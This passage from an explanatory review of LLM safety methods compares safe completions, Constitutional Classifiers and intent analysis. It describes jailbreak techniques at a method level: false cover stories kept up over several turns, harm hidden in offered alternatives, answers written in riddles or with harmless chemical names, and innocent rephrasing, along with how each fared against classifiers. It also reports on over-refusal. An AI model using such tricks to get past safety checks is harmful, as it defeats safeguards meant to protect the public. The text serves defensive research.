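The remaining unsafe answers were milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. People who rated answers without seeing OpenAI's rules broadly agreed with the automatic scores. They judged 90% of GPT-5's answers safe and 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. For the controlled pair, they found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, and the two models were similarly safe.

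The biggest gain in helpfulness came on malicious prompts, where the controlled model's score rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest possible score. Yuan and colleagues don't report separate results for translated or encoded requests. A rule about answers should apply in any language, but the model has to detect that its answer in Nepali breaks it.

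### When the safe alternative isn't safe

In *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, Wang, Sycara and Xie (2026) argue that safe completions create a new weakness. In their attack, another language model invents an innocent purpose related to the harmful goal and maintains it over several turns. They checked for harm in both the direct answer and any alternative the target model offered alongside a refusal. They call harm that appears only in the alternative *para-jailbreaking*. The table shows the attack's success rate on 100 AdvBench tasks.

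| Model | Total | Harm in the direct answer | Harm only in the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 12% | 51% |

Two older attacks that also use several turns succeeded on at most 2% of these tasks against GPT-5 and never against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The false purpose therefore seems to matter a great deal. On 100 tasks about weapons and hacking, the new attack had the same total against GPT-5, again mostly through alternatives.

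This is a serious problem for any method that relies on a model to judge its own answers. Whether a list of laboratory equipment is dangerous depends on what the reader will do with it. A model that believes a false cover story when it reads the request may also rely on it when judging the answer, and consider the list safe.

But the experiment doesn't show that safe completions made GPT-5 less safe overall. Its total was well below GPT-4o's, and most of the harm had moved from direct answers to alternatives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same problem, although the paper doesn't describe it as a safe-completion model. Attacking OpenAI's controlled pair would be a fairer test because those models differ only in their safety training. The scoring was also all-or-nothing, so it can't show whether the harmful alternatives were less detailed than GPT-4o's direct answers, as OpenAI's results would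 suggest.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) aims for a middle course, in which a model keeps a firm boundary on what it refuses and offers explanations and constructive alternatives when it declines.

### Separate classifiers for requests and answers

A developer can also give the checking to separate models that don't have to be helpful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The answer classifier reassesses the answer with every token, so it can stop it partway through.

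A written list of permitted and forbidden content, which the researchers call a constitution, defines what the classifiers detect. For example, it allows explanations of school chemistry but forbids instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. The same rules apply to everyone, so the classifiers don't need information about who is asking. This works best for a narrow field such as chemical or biological weapons, where hardly anyone needs the forbidden details from a chatbot.

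A language model writes the training examples from the constitution, and the researchers then translate, paraphrase and wrap them in known jailbreaks. They also train the request classifier to block attempts to agree on a code with the assistant. This directly addresses mismatched generalization by putting these disguises into the safety training.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version, with prizes of up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. The goal was to find a *universal* jailbreak, one method that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

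A later version of the classifiers focused on chemical weapons and was far more practical. It blocked 95% of automated attacks that included ciphers and translations, while the assistant's own safety training blocked 14%. The attack methods weren't in the training data, so the classifiers generalised to some new disguises, although the paper doesn't give separate results for ciphers or languages. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic and by more on chemistry questions, and running costs rose by 23.7%.

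The most successful human attackers often rephrased a forbidden question in innocent words, or drew out very long answers that happened to include some of the right details. Sharma and colleagues think that many of these answers exploited the scoring and would have been much less useful than answers from an unguarded model. Still, the attackers' choice fits the results of intent laundering. Attackers have more reason to use plain, innocent wording when a system recognises disguises.

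In further testing, the reconstruction requests described earlier got past the request classifier. Attackers also had the assistant write its answer in riddles or with harmless names for chemicals, so that a classifier couldn't interpret the answer without the question. These tricks made the assistant less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one combination and to 49% under another. This difference suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy even less.

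*Constitutional Classifiers++* responds by having one classifier read the answer together with the request. A reconstruction request often becomes recognisable once the assistant starts assembling the pieces, and a riddle is easier to interpret alongside the question that set it up. This made the system use more compute, so the researchers added a lightweight first check of the assistant's own activations, which passes only about 5.5% of conversations to a full classifier. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

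| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Activation check, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

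The final system uses far less computation. Its safety gain, considered alone, is less certain because testers found only one weakness in about 198,000 attempts, too few to estimate its rate precisely. At the older system's rate, they would be expected to find about 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence is stronger for the three new designs combined, in which testers found eight weaknesses when the old rate predicts almost 19. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Experts working outside the prize programme found some for the two-classifier cascade, but only with automated tools and a lot of effort.

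A refusal rate of 0.05% is one message in 2,000. Hardly any ordinary messages are about dangerous chemistry or biology, so the rate among chemistry students and researchers could be much higher.

### The case for still asking about intent

The best reason to keep an intent step is that judging an answer often requires understanding the request. Anthropic's older answer classifier failed on riddles because it didn't have the question. A model that first restates the underlying request gives any later check a readable version of that request.

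People also reveal their purpose more often than the identical-text argument might suggest. Some state it, like the user who wanted to hide payments from the police. When OpenAI introduced safe completions, it kept a rule that if a user clearly expresses a wish to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. A system that looked only at answers would ignore the user's purpose even when it was plain.

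Imperfect clues are also worth using, since an attacker has to do extra work to remove them. Xu and colleagues' filter blocked nearly all attacks using two kinds of disguise that had succeeded about half the time or more. Removing clues can also weaken the attack, because a question vague enough to look innocent may get a vague answer. This seems to have happened with many of the paraphrases in Anthropic's competition. But the effect is not reliable, since nearly all of the unsafe answers to the rewritten requests in *Intent Laundering* were still practical.

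Later messages can supply clues to the user's purpose that the first one lacked. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes an intent analyser that reads the whole conversation, because a harmful aim may emerge only gradually. It also takes several votes on each verdict and reconsiders the request if the result is too close. Wang and colleagues, whose attack depends on a false purpose, conclude that models need to reason more deeply about intent and context.

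A model that is unsure of the user's purpose could ask about it. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who had turned to chatbots for mental health support, participants described refusals as insulting when the model had mistaken them for a risk, and wanted a chance to explain themselves. A follow-up question would help honest users whose first message was badly worded, but it would do less to stop attackers, who can lie in their answer.

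Evidence that is harder to fake would have to come from outside the text. If the family's chatbot could check that the message came from a parent's password-protected phone, a child could no longer produce the clue by typing a phrase. A commercial service might use a verified employer, a professional licence or a long account history. Xu and colleagues suggest that a user's history could help, but nobody has yet measured how much. Relying on such evidence would also reduce users' privacy and exclude honest people who have no credentials.
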